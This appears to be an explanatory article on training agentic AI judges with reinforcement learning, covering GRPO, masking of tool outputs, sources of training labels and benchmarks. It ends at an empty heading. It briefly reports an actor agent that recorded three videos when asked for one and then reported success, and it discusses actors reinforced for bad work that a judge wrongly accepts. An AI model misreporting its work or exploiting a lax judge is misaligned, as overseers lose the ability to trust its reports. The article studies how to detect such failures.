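# Reinforcement Learning for Training Agentic Judges: How Exploration Is Rewarded

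## What is an agentic judge, and what does reinforcement learning do to it?

An agentic judge is a language model that investigates a piece of work before giving a verdict on it. It may run code, search documents, open files or operate the software that another model has used, and it bases its verdict on what it finds. Developers use such judges to compare models, to pick the best of several answers and to supply rewards for training other models. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a model makes many attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that receive high scores. It trains a judge by scoring the judge's own attempts rather than by showing it examples of good investigation, so what the judge learns depends heavily on how those attempts are scored.

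### Two letters, three kinds of judge

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, TIR-Judge, to write and run Python. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a case in which the judge must pick the better of two responses, A and B, to a user who wants a letter to a friend who has moved away. The letter must be in English and entirely in capitals, and the letter O must appear at least 40 times.

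A score-only reward model would read the request and one letter and return a number, such as 0.7, then do the same for the other letter. Developers typically build one by replacing a language model's next-word prediction layer with a layer that outputs a single value. Any counting would happen inside the network, where a reader cannot follow it.

A judge that reasons in text leaves a written record of its steps. Xu and colleagues gave the case to Qwen3-8B, an open model with no tools, which went through both letters line by line and counted 23 O's in A and 20 in B. By that count, both letters fail. It also marked both as fully capitalised. It then chose B, partly because B supposedly had more O's, although it had counted more in A.

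TIR-Judge, built on the same Qwen3-8B, wrote a few lines of code instead. When run, the code counted 58 O's in A and 60 in B, and showed that only A was in all capitals (B contains "remember" in lower case). TIR-Judge correctly chose A.

Counting errors, which Xu and colleagues blame for the text-only judge's failure, are only part of the explanation. Both letters clear the threshold of 40, so a perfect count would have left them tied. They differ in capitalization, which the text-only judge simply ticked off, while the code compared every character with its upper-case form. This is a single example chosen by the system's makers, so it illustrates the difference between the judges but doesn't measure its size.

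### What counts as agentic

The November version of *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) classifies a judge as agentic if it performs explicit checks whose results can change the verdict. This test concerns procedure, so TIR-Judge would still be an agentic judge if it had got the letters wrong. The test has three conditions: the system's purpose is to reach a verdict on a specified piece of work; at least one operation obtains evidence, tests a particular claim or constraint, or reassesses a judgment in light of another check; and the result of that operation feeds into the verdict. The verdict need not change on every input, since many good checks only confirm a first impression.

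Ten copies of a model that each score an answer and then vote do not qualify as an agentic judge, even if each copy plays a different character, because they only repeat the same overall scoring. A judge that writes a checking plan but never carries it out does not qualify either. A fixed script that runs a program's tests and passes the log to a model does qualify, and so does a debate in which one model revises its assessment after reading another's critique, even if neither model uses a tool.

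That is a wide net. You and colleagues sort what it catches by who or what controls the checking, and they distinguish three modes.

- **Prescribed steps.** The designer fixes the sequence. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a deterministic program passes a finished piece of work through claim extraction, the drawing up of checks, their execution and a review of the evidence, using six language-model roles, and folds the results into a verdict. For the letters, this would mean running the same count and the same capitals test on every case.
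- **Planning from the input.** The judge reads the case, writes a plan suited to it, and then executes the plan. It would find three constraints in the user's request and draw up a check for each.
- **Revision after observations.** A result alters what the judge does next. If the count came back as 39, the judge might look again at whether the code had missed lower-case o's.

One system can combine all three. The January 2026 version of the survey instead arranged judges in a progression from "procedural" through "reactive" to "self-evolving". The later scheme describes design choices and no longer suggests that every judge is moving towards autonomy.

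The control mode matters for training because reinforcement learning can only change behaviour that the model produces. If a script decides which tests to run, the model can learn to read the log better but not to choose better tests. The interesting cases are judges that choose at least some of their own checks. In practice those checks are mostly code and search. In the 34 tool-using judges they classified by hand, You and colleagues counted 60 uses of some type of tool, 17 of which were code execution.

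### Judging as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs the task in a particular form, with states, actions, observations and a reward. You and colleagues describe an agentic judgment as a loop, which unrolls like this:

$$s_0 \rightarrow a_0 \rightarrow o_0 \rightarrow s_1 \rightarrow a_1 \rightarrow o_1 \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow s_T \rightarrow \hat{y}$$

The state $s_t$ is everything the judge can use at step $t$: the request, the work, its own notes and the results so far. The policy $\pi$, which is the language model itself, produces an action $a_t$ from that state. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the old state, action and observation together determine the next state. After the last step $T$, the judge bases its verdict $\hat{y}$ on the final state. For a single language model, updating the state usually just means appending text to the context.

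The judge can reason, call a tool, or stop and give a verdict. In *VERLTOOL* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an open-source framework for this kind of training, each tool call ends with a marker that halts the model's writing. A separate server then runs the tool and its output goes into the context before the model resumes. The whole sequence of actions and tool outputs is called a rollout. In the letters case, the starting state holds the request and both letters, one action contains reasoning and the code, the observation is what the interpreter printed, and the final action is the verdict "A".

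In the simplest design, the judge receives one reward, after it gives its verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the outcome label (the verdict the trainers treat as correct) and 0 if it does not. The judge must learn from that one number what to check and when it has checked enough.

What counts as a match depends on the form of the verdict. Xu and colleagues train on three forms:

| Form | Input | Verdict | Reward of 1 when |
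|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One response | A score | The better response of a pair gets the higher score |
| Pairwise | Two responses | The preferred one | The choice matches the label |
| Listwise | Three or more responses | The best one | The choice matches the label |

A pointwise score suits grading a single piece of work, and its simplest case is a plain "correct" or "incorrect". Pairwise verdicts suit ranking, though a full ranking takes many comparisons, since ten answers make 45 pairs. The form also affects how often a random guess earns the reward, which is half the time when the judge picks between two responses and a quarter of the time when it picks among four.

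### How a group of rollouts changes the judge

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. Policy-gradient methods train the judge by changing those probabilities. The trainer has the judge attempt a case, scores the attempt, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of good attempts more probable and those of bad attempts less probable. This doesn't require information about how the Python interpreter works or which step made an attempt good.

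It does need a standard of comparison, since a reward of 1 means little on a case that the judge always gets right. The difference between a rollout's reward and that standard is, roughly, its advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used earlier method, gets the standard from a second network that predicts the expected reward and is often about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The trainer samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same input and compares each with the others:

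$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and every token the model wrote in that rollout receives the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$. Two more terms limit how far a single update can move the model and keep it near its starting point.

Suppose a judge in training makes four attempts at the letters. The attempts are invented, but the arithmetic is GRPO's.

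| Rollout | What the judge does | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs code for the O's and the capitals | A | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Runs nothing and guesses | A | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Miscounts in text | B | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Runs code for the O's only, gets 58 against 60 | B | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are plus and minus one. The lucky guess receives the same reward as the investigation. Training makes one of the two rollouts that ran code more likely and the other less likely, so, leaving aside differences in length, this group gives no net push towards running code. It does favour the code that checked capitals over the code that did not. A general habit of using the tool can only come from the average over many cases, and only if rollouts that use it reach the right verdict more often than those that do not.

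If only rollout 1 had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The one success would get an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation thus magnifies a rare success, and equally a rare failure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, but also notes that removing it gives less weight to questions with only a few correct attempts, which may be valuable to learn from.

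Now let all four rollouts choose A. Every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the parameters do not move. It makes no difference whether the four investigated thoroughly or guessed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a neat general version for rewards of 0 or 1. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are right, the update equals the contrast between the right rollouts and the wrong ones, multiplied by

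$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

With four rollouts this factor is 0.5 for an even split, about 0.43 when one or three are right, and zero when none or all are. (The result covers the first update after sampling and sets the limiting terms aside.)

Unanimous groups are common. If a model succeeds on a case with probability $p$, a group of size $G$ is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this to 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates, and found that 59% of groups would yield no update at a group size of four, 44% at eight, and still 17% at 64. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO that Xu and colleagues use for TIR-Judge, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. REINFORCE++ instead compares rollouts across a whole batch of different inputs.

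Those percentages come from solving problems, and judging differs because random guesses are often right. A model that cannot solve a hard problem fails all four attempts, so the group provides no training signal, whereas a judge that cannot tell which of two answers is better is still right half the time. If its guesses are independent, a group of four has mixed results in seven cases out of eight, and GRPO computes advantages from those guesses. The resulting updates cancel out in the long run, but they add noise, and a filter that removes unanimous groups doesn't remove these mixed ones.

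*DAPO*'s filter checks only rewards, so it can keep a group with mixed rewards in which the judge never called a tool. GRPO can then favour one way of guessing over another, but it cannot compare guessing with investigating. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) trains a judge to find security flaws by querying a graph of a program's code, and gives this problem as the reason for a cold start. Before reinforcement learning begins, the judge learns to imitate example investigations produced by a stronger model. This step is less necessary if the starting model already writes a little code when prompted, because GRPO then has some investigations to compare with the guesses.

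### Why tool outputs stay out of the loss

A rollout contains text from two sources. The judge wrote the code, and the interpreter returned the line giving 58 as the number of O's in letter A. If training made every token of a successful rollout more probable, it would also teach the judge to make up the interpreter's output, when the judge is supposed to get that output by running the code.

The mathematics already points to the remedy. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026), a system that learns to check misinformation in text and images, builds the probability of a rollout $\tau$ on input $x$ from the policy's own actions. In logarithms, and with $h_k$ standing for everything in the context before action $a_k$, this comes to

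$$\log P_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \sum_k \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k).$$

The sum runs over the actions alone. The observations appear only in $h_k$, as conditions, because the environment supplies them and the parameters $\theta$ do not affect how it does so. Trainers therefore mask the observation tokens, which excludes them from the loss (the quantity that training minimises). Jiang and colleagues sum over action tokens only and divide by the number of those tokens. They warn that including text the model did not write can destabilise training. Xu and colleagues say that without the mask the model may memorise outputs.

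The mask leaves the observations in the context, so the judge still reads "58" before it writes its verdict. Training still adjusts how the judge responds to that number.

### Two rewards that are easy to confuse

So far, the model being trained has been the judge, with a reward that comes from comparing its verdict with an outcome label. But people often train a judge in order to use its verdicts as rewards for another model, the actor. If the actor is learning to write letters, the trained judge reads each letter, its verdict becomes the actor's reward, and the update changes the actor. The word "verifier" can be confusing here because writers on GRPO use it for the program that compares an answer with the label, while others use it for the judge.

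If a judge accepts a bad letter during its own training, the label exposes the mistake and the judge loses reward. During the actor's training there is normally no label, because a label would make the judge unnecessary, so the actor is rewarded for the bad letter and becomes more likely to write others like it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives this risk of reinforcing bad behaviour as one reason for stricter checking. It deals with judges for long tasks where the evidence is spread across the actor's answer, its activity log and the state of the software.

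Success at one job also doesn't guarantee success at the other. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish three uses of a judge's output: selecting among finished answers, filtering training data, and rewarding an actor during reinforcement learning. They conclude that accuracy on the usual benchmarks may not predict performance in these uses. A judge that picks the better of two fixed answers 90% of the time has been tested only on the answers in the benchmark, but an actor in training keeps producing new ones and will produce more of any kind that the judge wrongly accepts.

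### Before judges learned to use tools

Judges that reason and judges that use tools developed separately. Zhang and colleagues' Generative Verifiers had a model write out a step-by-step check of a mathematical answer, then used the probability of the word "Yes" or "No" as the score. In 2025 several groups applied reinforcement learning to judges of this kind, including JudgeLRM, J1 and RM-R1. All three reason in text alone, and RM-R1 writes its own grading criteria before applying them. Zhuge and colleagues' Agent-as-a-Judge used tools to examine the work of coding agents, with modules that mapped a project's files, located and read the relevant ones, and searched them. Like most tool-using judges of its time, it relied on instructions in the prompt for how to use the tools, and no reward shaped when the model used them.

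Xu and colleagues' comparison shows the limits of what reinforcement learning did for these text-only judges. A 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 picked the correct answer in 91.2% of pairs on competition mathematics problems, but in only 53.0% of pairs from IFEval, the set of instruction-following tasks that supplied the two letters. Random guessing would score 50%. On IFEval, J1 at a similar size scored 54.0%, and a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 still reached only 63.3%. These judges had learned to reason at length about an answer, but many IFEval constraints require counting and exact comparison, which a few lines of code could check.

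## What does a judge gain by exploring, and how well do untrained models do it?

In the letters case, the judge had both letters in full, and running code only kept it from miscounting. Often, though, the deciding fact is not in the judge's input. A passive judge, which cannot gather evidence beyond its input, may not be able to tell from a screenshot of a spreadsheet with the right numbers whether the actor saved the file. A ticked box in a settings window does not show which value the program will load when it next starts. A judge that reads a program's source can predict its output on an untried input, but the prediction may be wrong, and running the program shows the actual output.

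Better reasoning cannot close this gap. If $x$ is everything a passive judge sees and $y$ is the correct verdict, no passive judge can be right more often than

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_y P(y \mid x)\big].$$

Suppose 70% of the runs that end on a particular screen saved the file and 30% did not. A passive judge can do no better than pass them all and be right 70% of the time, however capable its model is. Opening the file lets a judge tell which runs saved it.

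Screenshots can also make a successful run look like a failure. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an actor that had to copy ID numbers into a new spreadsheet column and pad them to seven digits. It did so from the command line, but the open spreadsheet window never refreshed. GPT-5.5, judging from screenshots, scored the run zero. When the same model had access to the machine, it opened the file and found the padded numbers in every row.

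### Three sources of evidence

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, distinguish three places where a judge can look. Their system, Google's VeriCUA, judges agents that operate phones and computers, and it explores by prompting and fixed rules, without training. (Wang and colleagues' *VeriCUA* (2026) is an unrelated judge of the same name that does learn by reinforcement.)

| Source | What the judge inspects | What it leaves open |
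|---|---|---|
| Recorded run | Past screenshots, the actor's actions and its written reasoning | Whether an attempted action took effect |
| Current screen | A fresh screenshot or a list of the interface's elements | Whether a visible change will persist |
| Stored state | Files, databases and saved settings | What the user currently sees |

In a recorded run, a screenshot taken after an action can show the action's effect, but the actor's message that it has finished is only a claim. Google's VeriCUA uses such claims to guide its search but never counts a requirement as met because of a claim alone.

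### From an instruction to a verdict

One of Sun and colleagues' cases shows why this matters. An actor had to record one video on an Android phone, but it recorded three and reported success.

Google's VeriCUA first inspects the context: the installed apps, the relevant folders and the structure of any databases it can read. It also has a record of the phone's storage from before the actor began. It then writes its requirements, marking each as hard (the run fails without it) or soft. Its prompt defines "take one video" as exactly one new video. The judge uses the context to decide where to look, not to add conditions, so a video in any standard media folder would count.

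Next, the judge writes its checks. Where it can, it writes two for each hard requirement, each inspecting a different place. A check consists of read-only commands and a test of their output. For example, one check might list the new files in the media store and count them.

Fixed rules then combine the findings. They mark a requirement as met after one confirmation from stored state, and as unmet after two separate refutations. Otherwise, the requirement remains unknown. The run succeeds if every hard requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. If some remain unknown and none is unmet, the judge abstains. Here the media store showed the extra clips, and the judge failed the run. Both of the judges that Sun and colleagues used for comparison had passed it.

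### What the abstentions do to the score

Sun and colleagues tested the system on live machines against a one-pass judge that used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. AndroidWorld has phone tasks, OSWorld has desktop tasks, and ScienceBoard has tasks in scientific software. A false accept is a failed run that the judge passes.

| Environment | Judge | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted | Runs decided | Accuracy when decided |
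|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | One-pass | 78.4% | 15.4% | 100% | 78.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Google's VeriCUA | 90.5% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | One-pass | 73.4% | 27.9% | 100% | 73.4% |
| OSWorld | Google's VeriCUA | 79.5% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | One-pass | 71.6% | 24.8% | 100% | 71.6% |
| ScienceBoard | Google's VeriCUA | 86.4% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

The accuracy column counts every abstention as a "fail" verdict, so the judge gets credit for abstaining on runs that failed. On OSWorld, it decided 78% of runs and was correct on 88.7% of those, or 69% of all runs. The remaining ten points of its 79.5% accuracy come from abstentions. Not counting abstentions, it gave fewer correct verdicts than the one-pass judge on OSWorld and about as many on AndroidWorld.

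Exploring made the judge more cautious. In all three environments, it accepted at most about half as many failed runs as the one-pass judge, which is what a developer wants when choosing runs to reward. The drawback is that some good runs go unrewarded. On OSWorld, the exploring judge accepted 71.3% of the successful runs, compared with 75.0% for the one-pass judge.

The one-pass judge was also a weak baseline, since it saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. On OSReward, a collection of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, a one-pass judge with the same model and the last five screenshots scored 87.0%, while Google's VeriCUA scored 87.2%. Exploration helped much more on the 284 hardest runs, where the one-pass judge scored 57.0% and VeriCUA scored 70.4%. But a recording contains no stored state to open, so VeriCUA could only examine the recording more closely, which used about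 350,000 tokens or more per run.

On a live phone, the exploring judge outscored the one-pass judge only when it could read stored state. When Sun and colleagues restricted it to the graphical interface, it settled only 45% of the AndroidWorld runs and scored 77.0%, slightly below the one-pass judge. When it could also read files and databases, it settled 82% and scored 90.5%. It made three false accepts in each condition.

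### The same models with and without tools

Those tests compare whole systems, which differ in their instructions and rules as well as their access. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different Shi from the one behind *Interactive Reward Agent*) comes closer to isolating access. It has 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs across web search, data systems and office software. For the data and office tasks, it replays the actor's actions to rebuild the state they left behind, which the judge can inspect with tools. For the search tasks, the judge can browse the web.

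Each judge's score is its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted runs that really succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs that the judge accepted). A judge that accepts every run gets 0.67 on a set where half the runs succeeded. Two models were tested on the whole set both with and without exploring, and exploring raised each model's F1 by about 0.13 on average.

| Set | Runs | GPT-5-mini, without and with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, without and with tools |
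|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 27 | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| Deep search | 156 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.63 → 0.82 |
| File systems | 129 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.60 → 0.73 |
| Databases | 100 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.73 |
| PowerPoint | 42 | 0.45 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.83 |
| Word | 24 | 0.48 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Excel | 38 | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.70 → 0.80 |

Office documents account for much of the average, especially for GPT-5-mini. Each set has equal weight, so the three office sets make up three sevenths of the average but only a fifth of the runs. GPT-5-mini's gain on databases is so small that it could be noise. A better passive judge can also beat a weaker agentic one. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.75 without tools, while GPT-5-mini averaged 0.72 with them.

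F1 does not separately show how often a judge accepts failed runs, which matters more for a reward. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 91% of the successful file-system runs, up from 70%, but it was hardly any better at rejecting failed ones, accepting 49% of them compared with 50% without tools. On deep search, its false-accept rate rose from 21% to 36% with tools.

Some models did worse with tools in some settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on wide search and PowerPoint but fell from 0.70 to 0.63 on file systems. GPT-5-mini gained on wide search under one agent framework but dropped to 0.51 under another that made it write out its reasoning before each action. More reasoning effort did not reliably help either. Raising GPT-5-mini's effort from low to medium lifted its average from 0.72 to 0.76, but high effort lowered it to 0.74.

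### Finding the evidence and still getting it wrong

Shi and colleagues classified the errors DeepSeek-V3.2 made as a judge on AJ-Bench. In every set, fewer than a quarter of the errors came from failing to call a tool or calling the wrong one. Most came from misreading a tool's output or reasoning badly from sound evidence.

In one case the actor had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The judge compared every file, found seven duplicate pairs and confirmed that one file from each pair was still in the original folder. It considered the strict reading of the instruction, under which the run had failed, but passed the run because the actor's interpretation was "defensible".

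Another actor had to fix a neural network in which one layer had the wrong input size, but it added an unrelated line of code instead. The judge read the whole file and followed the data through several layers, but never checked the faulty layer's input size. Shi and colleagues count this as misread output, but it looks at least as much like a failure to choose the right check. This suggests that judges explore badly more often than the paper's categories indicate.

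### Judges that operate the interface

Three other systems have a prompted judge explore the software after the actor has finished. They differ mainly in how they decide where to look.

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits judging between two models. A general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, plans what to look for, and a second model, trained to operate phones but not to judge, searches for it. If the task was to take two photos, the second model opens the gallery and looks for them. Gemini then compares claims drawn from the actor's run with claims drawn from the search. On more than 3,000 runs, mostly on Android, ProRe averaged 93.7% accuracy, against 88.4% for the best passive judge.

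The argument for this division is that searching for information is usually easier than carrying out the task. On AndroidWorld, the phone model completed 66.7% of the searches in about six steps each, but only 53.6% of the original tasks, which took it about fifteen steps each.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VAGEN, a judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that starts with the evidence that is easiest to get. It first checks the final screenshot and a summary of the actor's actions. If those leave doubt, it retrieves earlier screenshots, and it runs commands or operates the interface only after that. On OSWorld runs with human labels, VAGEN scored 92.9%, against 87.3% for ProRe and 84.7% for the best passive judge. Removing its tools for the live machine lowered its score by 4.6 points (on labels from the benchmark's own scripts), and removing the staged instructions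 lowered it by 2.3.

The Interactive Reward Agent lists conditions for success, then investigates them one at a time. Its reward is the fraction that hold, and anything above 0.8 counts as success. Shi and colleagues tested it on 321 desktop runs, only 40 of which were of a kind that can usually be judged from the visible interface. It beat a screenshot-only judge built on the same model by 8.4 points with GPT-5.5, 9.1 with GPT-5.4 and 6.2 with the open model Qwen3.6. The typical run took five to nine times as many tokens, and a few took far more. An actor trained with its rewards reached a 34.0% success rate on OSWorld, close to the 34.9% reached with rewards from the benchmark's own scripts.

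The judge's mistakes mostly began with the conditions. In one case, it had to decide whether an actor had mirrored an image. It found the flip in the editor's undo history and passed the run, even though a save dialog was still open and the actor had never saved the result.

Live access also lets a judge disturb the evidence. While checking whether a video player's setting would persist after a restart, the same agent tried three times to close the player and missed the button each time. It then found the answer in a configuration file. Google's VeriCUA avoids this risk by allowing only read-only commands.

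### What training would have to add

The ability to search did little by itself to improve accuracy in some of these experiments. When Dai and colleagues added search to a passive judge but replaced the planner with a generic question about what to check, accuracy rose only from 88.8% to 89.5%. False accepts fell from 7.7% of all runs to 2.6%, but false rejects (successful runs that the judge fails) rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. When a weaker model did the searching in the full system, accuracy fell to about 86%, below the 88.8% achieved without search.

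Shi and colleagues saw a similar split between models. Letting GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 explore the interface without a list of conditions improved both precision and recall. Qwen3.6 became more precise, but its recall fell sharply. Shi and colleagues attribute this to unreliable navigation, which can lead a model to mistake its own failure to find something for proof that the actor failed. Qwen3.6 recovered when it had conditions to check and direct access to files. It still made 7.3 tool calls per run, about half of them in the interface, while the two GPT models made about 2.5 and mostly ran commands.

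The pattern extends beyond computer use, since a code tool does little for untrained Qwen3 judges and sometimes makes them worse. Using a stronger model does not fully solve the problem either, as the performance of prompted judges up to GPT-5.4 levels off on computer-use tasks. Careful instructions can give a judge a list of conditions or an order in which to look, but they cannot ensure that it picks the check that would expose a particular mistake, reads the result correctly, or can tell a missing file from a search in the wrong folder. Could a model learn those skills from a reward, and which behavior would have to be rewarded?

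## Where do the correct verdicts used in training come from?

Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts requires knowing what those verdicts are, so this kind of reinforcement learning can only use cases with an outcome label. The trainers get the verdict from another source, but the judge isn't told it and has to reach it by investigating. The hope is that the judge will later investigate just as well on work that nobody has checked, which is what people want it for.

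In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ARBITER, a judge for competitive programming code. ARBITER receives a problem statement, one program and a sandbox for running code. A separate server runs the same program on the contest's hidden tests, and the result becomes the label. ARBITER never sees those tests or the reference solution, because it could use them to look up the verdict.

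Other sources of labels rest on other kinds of private knowledge.

| Source of the label | What the trainers have and the judge lacks | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | The correct final answer | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Hidden tests | Test inputs and the expected results | Bugs that no test triggers |
| Check of application state | A script that inspects what the task should have changed | Anything the script does not inspect |
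| Human preference | People's choice between answers | Whether the preferred answer is true |
| Constructed pair | How each answer came about | Whether the "worse" answer really is worse |

One training set can mix several of these sources. Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge on about 26,000 pairs. Some came from existing preference data on helpfulness, safety and other subjects. For the rest, four open models answered problems with known solutions or requests with constraints that a program can test, and a script marked each answer right or wrong.

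For computer-use tasks, Wang and colleagues' *VeriCUA* takes the correct verdict from an executable check of the machine. The result is recorded before the judge starts investigating, because the judge's clicks could change what the check finds.

Trainers can also get labels from another language model, but the judge then learns to agree with that model, including its mistakes. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier judges that reason in text and lists only two, the Self-Taught Evaluator and J1, as avoiding labels from people or other models.

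### Pairs made with and without a document

Long factual answers are expensive to label, since someone has to check many claims in each. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, avoid the expense with a procedure called OpenRM-Lib:

1. Take a document, such as a Wikipedia passage or a research paper.
2. Have a language model write a question that the document answers.
3. Have one model answer the question twice, once with the document and once from memory, and label the first answer better.

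The dataset contains more than 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs of answers to general, scientific and medical questions, with each answer about 600 tokens long. The same model writes both answers in a pair, so a judge cannot earn the reward by recognising the stronger model's writing.

The label records whether an answer was written with a paper at hand or from memory, though, which is only an indirect measure of its quality. If the model already knew the subject, its answer from memory may be just as good. Even when the label is correct, the judge may be able to guess it easily. A model with a paper tends to mention names and details that a model writing from memory leaves out, and a judge could learn to favour such details without checking them.

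Hu and colleagues further trained RM-R1, a text-only judge with 7 billion parameters, on the same pairs, still without tools. The table shows how often it and two larger models picked the answer labelled as better.

| Judge | Search | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | No | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.17% |
| RM-R1, trained further | No | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.00% |
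| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 74.6% | 49.2% | 51.1% | 58.30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 75.6% | 56.1% | 58.0% | 63.23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 75.0% | 46.0% | 33.0% | 51.33% |

RM-R1 gained almost 14 points without being able to look anything up. Hu and colleagues treat its final score of 68% as a sign of how limited a judge without tools remains, but the score also suggests that the labels are partly predictable without checking any facts. Another possible explanation is that the extra training helped RM-R1 use knowledge it already had. But RM-R1 is a small model, and it probably did not outscore Claude Opus 4.1 using search by knowing more. Its largest gain came on the scientific questions, where both of the larger models scored close to chance without search.

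A sample pair in the paper shows what a cue might look like. The question is about a method for sorting French literary texts by genre. One answer opens with a statement that "the provided information does not discuss" the method and that what follows relies on the writer's own knowledge. The other names the 2014 competition that set the task, which isn't in the question. Hu and colleagues don't show the label, but the first answer's opening sentence seems to give it away.

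DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 33% on medical questions, far below chance, so it apparently chose the answer written from memory about two times in three. Either those answers misled it or many of the labels are wrong, and one cannot tell which from the scores alone. Search does seem to help, since Hu and colleagues' own judge, OpenReward, reached 91.33% after training on these pairs with search. Training the same judge in the same way without search would show how much it helps.

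### Giving ordinary requests a known verdict

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer or source document to check a response against. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made labelled pairs of responses from 17,000 such requests, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. For each request, a language model wrote a "noisy" variant and then answered the variant. That answer became the worse response to the original request.

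Suppose a user asks for a week of vegetarian dinners and the variant of that request drops the word "vegetarian". The menu written for the variant may be sensible and well written, but it contains chicken. Because that menu answers the altered request, the trainers know it is the worse one without reading either.

A judge trained on such pairs learns to notice when an answer misses the request, which is a narrower skill than predicting which of two relevant answers people would prefer. The judge does not need to explore to learn this, because everything that distinguishes the two menus is already in its input. This was not a problem for J1, a text-only judge, but an agentic judge needs at least some cases where a check reveals something that careful reading would miss.

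Whitehouse and colleagues added 5,000 mathematics problems, for which the worse response is one that did not reach the known answer. They then presented every pair in both orders, because judges often favour the response in a particular position. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. With both orders in the data, always choosing the first response earns the reward exactly half the time.

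This alone did not stop verdicts from flipping when the order of the responses changed. Compared with training on one random order per pair, it reduced the share of verdicts that flipped from 32.9% to 27.7% on JudgeBench, but the share stayed at about 37% on PPE Correctness, a larger benchmark of responses with checkable answers. Rewarding the judge only when it got both orders right lowered the share on PPE Correctness to 28.7%.

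### Which cases are worth training on

A case needs a label, but a label alone doesn't make it useful for training, because under GRPO the judge learns nothing from a case that it always or never gets right. The training signal shrinks gradually as the judge masters a case. By Qin and colleagues' measure, the signal is 0.5 when the judge gets the case right half the time, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. Discarding the cases that the judge never gets right also helps because in some of them the judge may be right and the label wrong.

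A case's usefulness depends on more than its difficulty. JURIST is a small text-only judge that picks between programs, and unit tests supply all its labels. Its plentiful training cases use older, easier problems and programs written by weaker models than the ones whose programs it will judge in use. Qin and colleagues also had a small set of newer cases with programs from stronger models, which they used to learn a weight for each group of older cases. A group's weight rises when the judge can still learn from its cases and learning from them also reduces the judge's loss on the newer set.

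They compared this with simpler ways of using the same data, measuring how often the selected program passed all its tests on 131 later problems.

| Training data | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Older cases, equal weights | 83.4% | 69.0% |
| Newer cases only | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Both sets pooled | 82.8% | 67.7% |
| Older cases, filtered to match the newer mix | 82.2% | 66.9% |
| Older cases, learned weights | 84.7% | 71.6% |

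Somewhat surprisingly, adding the newer cases to the pool did not help. Learned weights helped, but the overall gain of 1.4 points amounts to fewer than two problems. Each figure averages ten runs of the judge at test time, so it accounts for randomness in sampling verdicts but not for differences between training runs.

Researchers also have to choose the incorrect work in the training set carefully. If a program fails every test, a judge can reject it after running one example and learns little about searching for bugs. Deng and colleagues collected 20,000 programs for 6,145 problems, with at most five per problem. Of the faulty programs, 46.8% were near-misses that scored between 76 and 99 out of 100. These programs pass most of the official tests, so a judge usually has to devise an unusual input to expose their bugs.

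Only 15% of the 20,000 programs were correct, so a judge could be right 85% of the time by rejecting everything. A pairwise judge can't do this, because every pair contains one better answer. A judge that rejects every program also gets a perfect verdict score on the parts of UOJ-Bench that Deng and colleagues used to evaluate ARBITER, because those parts contain only faulty programs. They therefore built a second benchmark, USACO-Judge, with one correct program for every two faulty ones.

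### When the label is wrong

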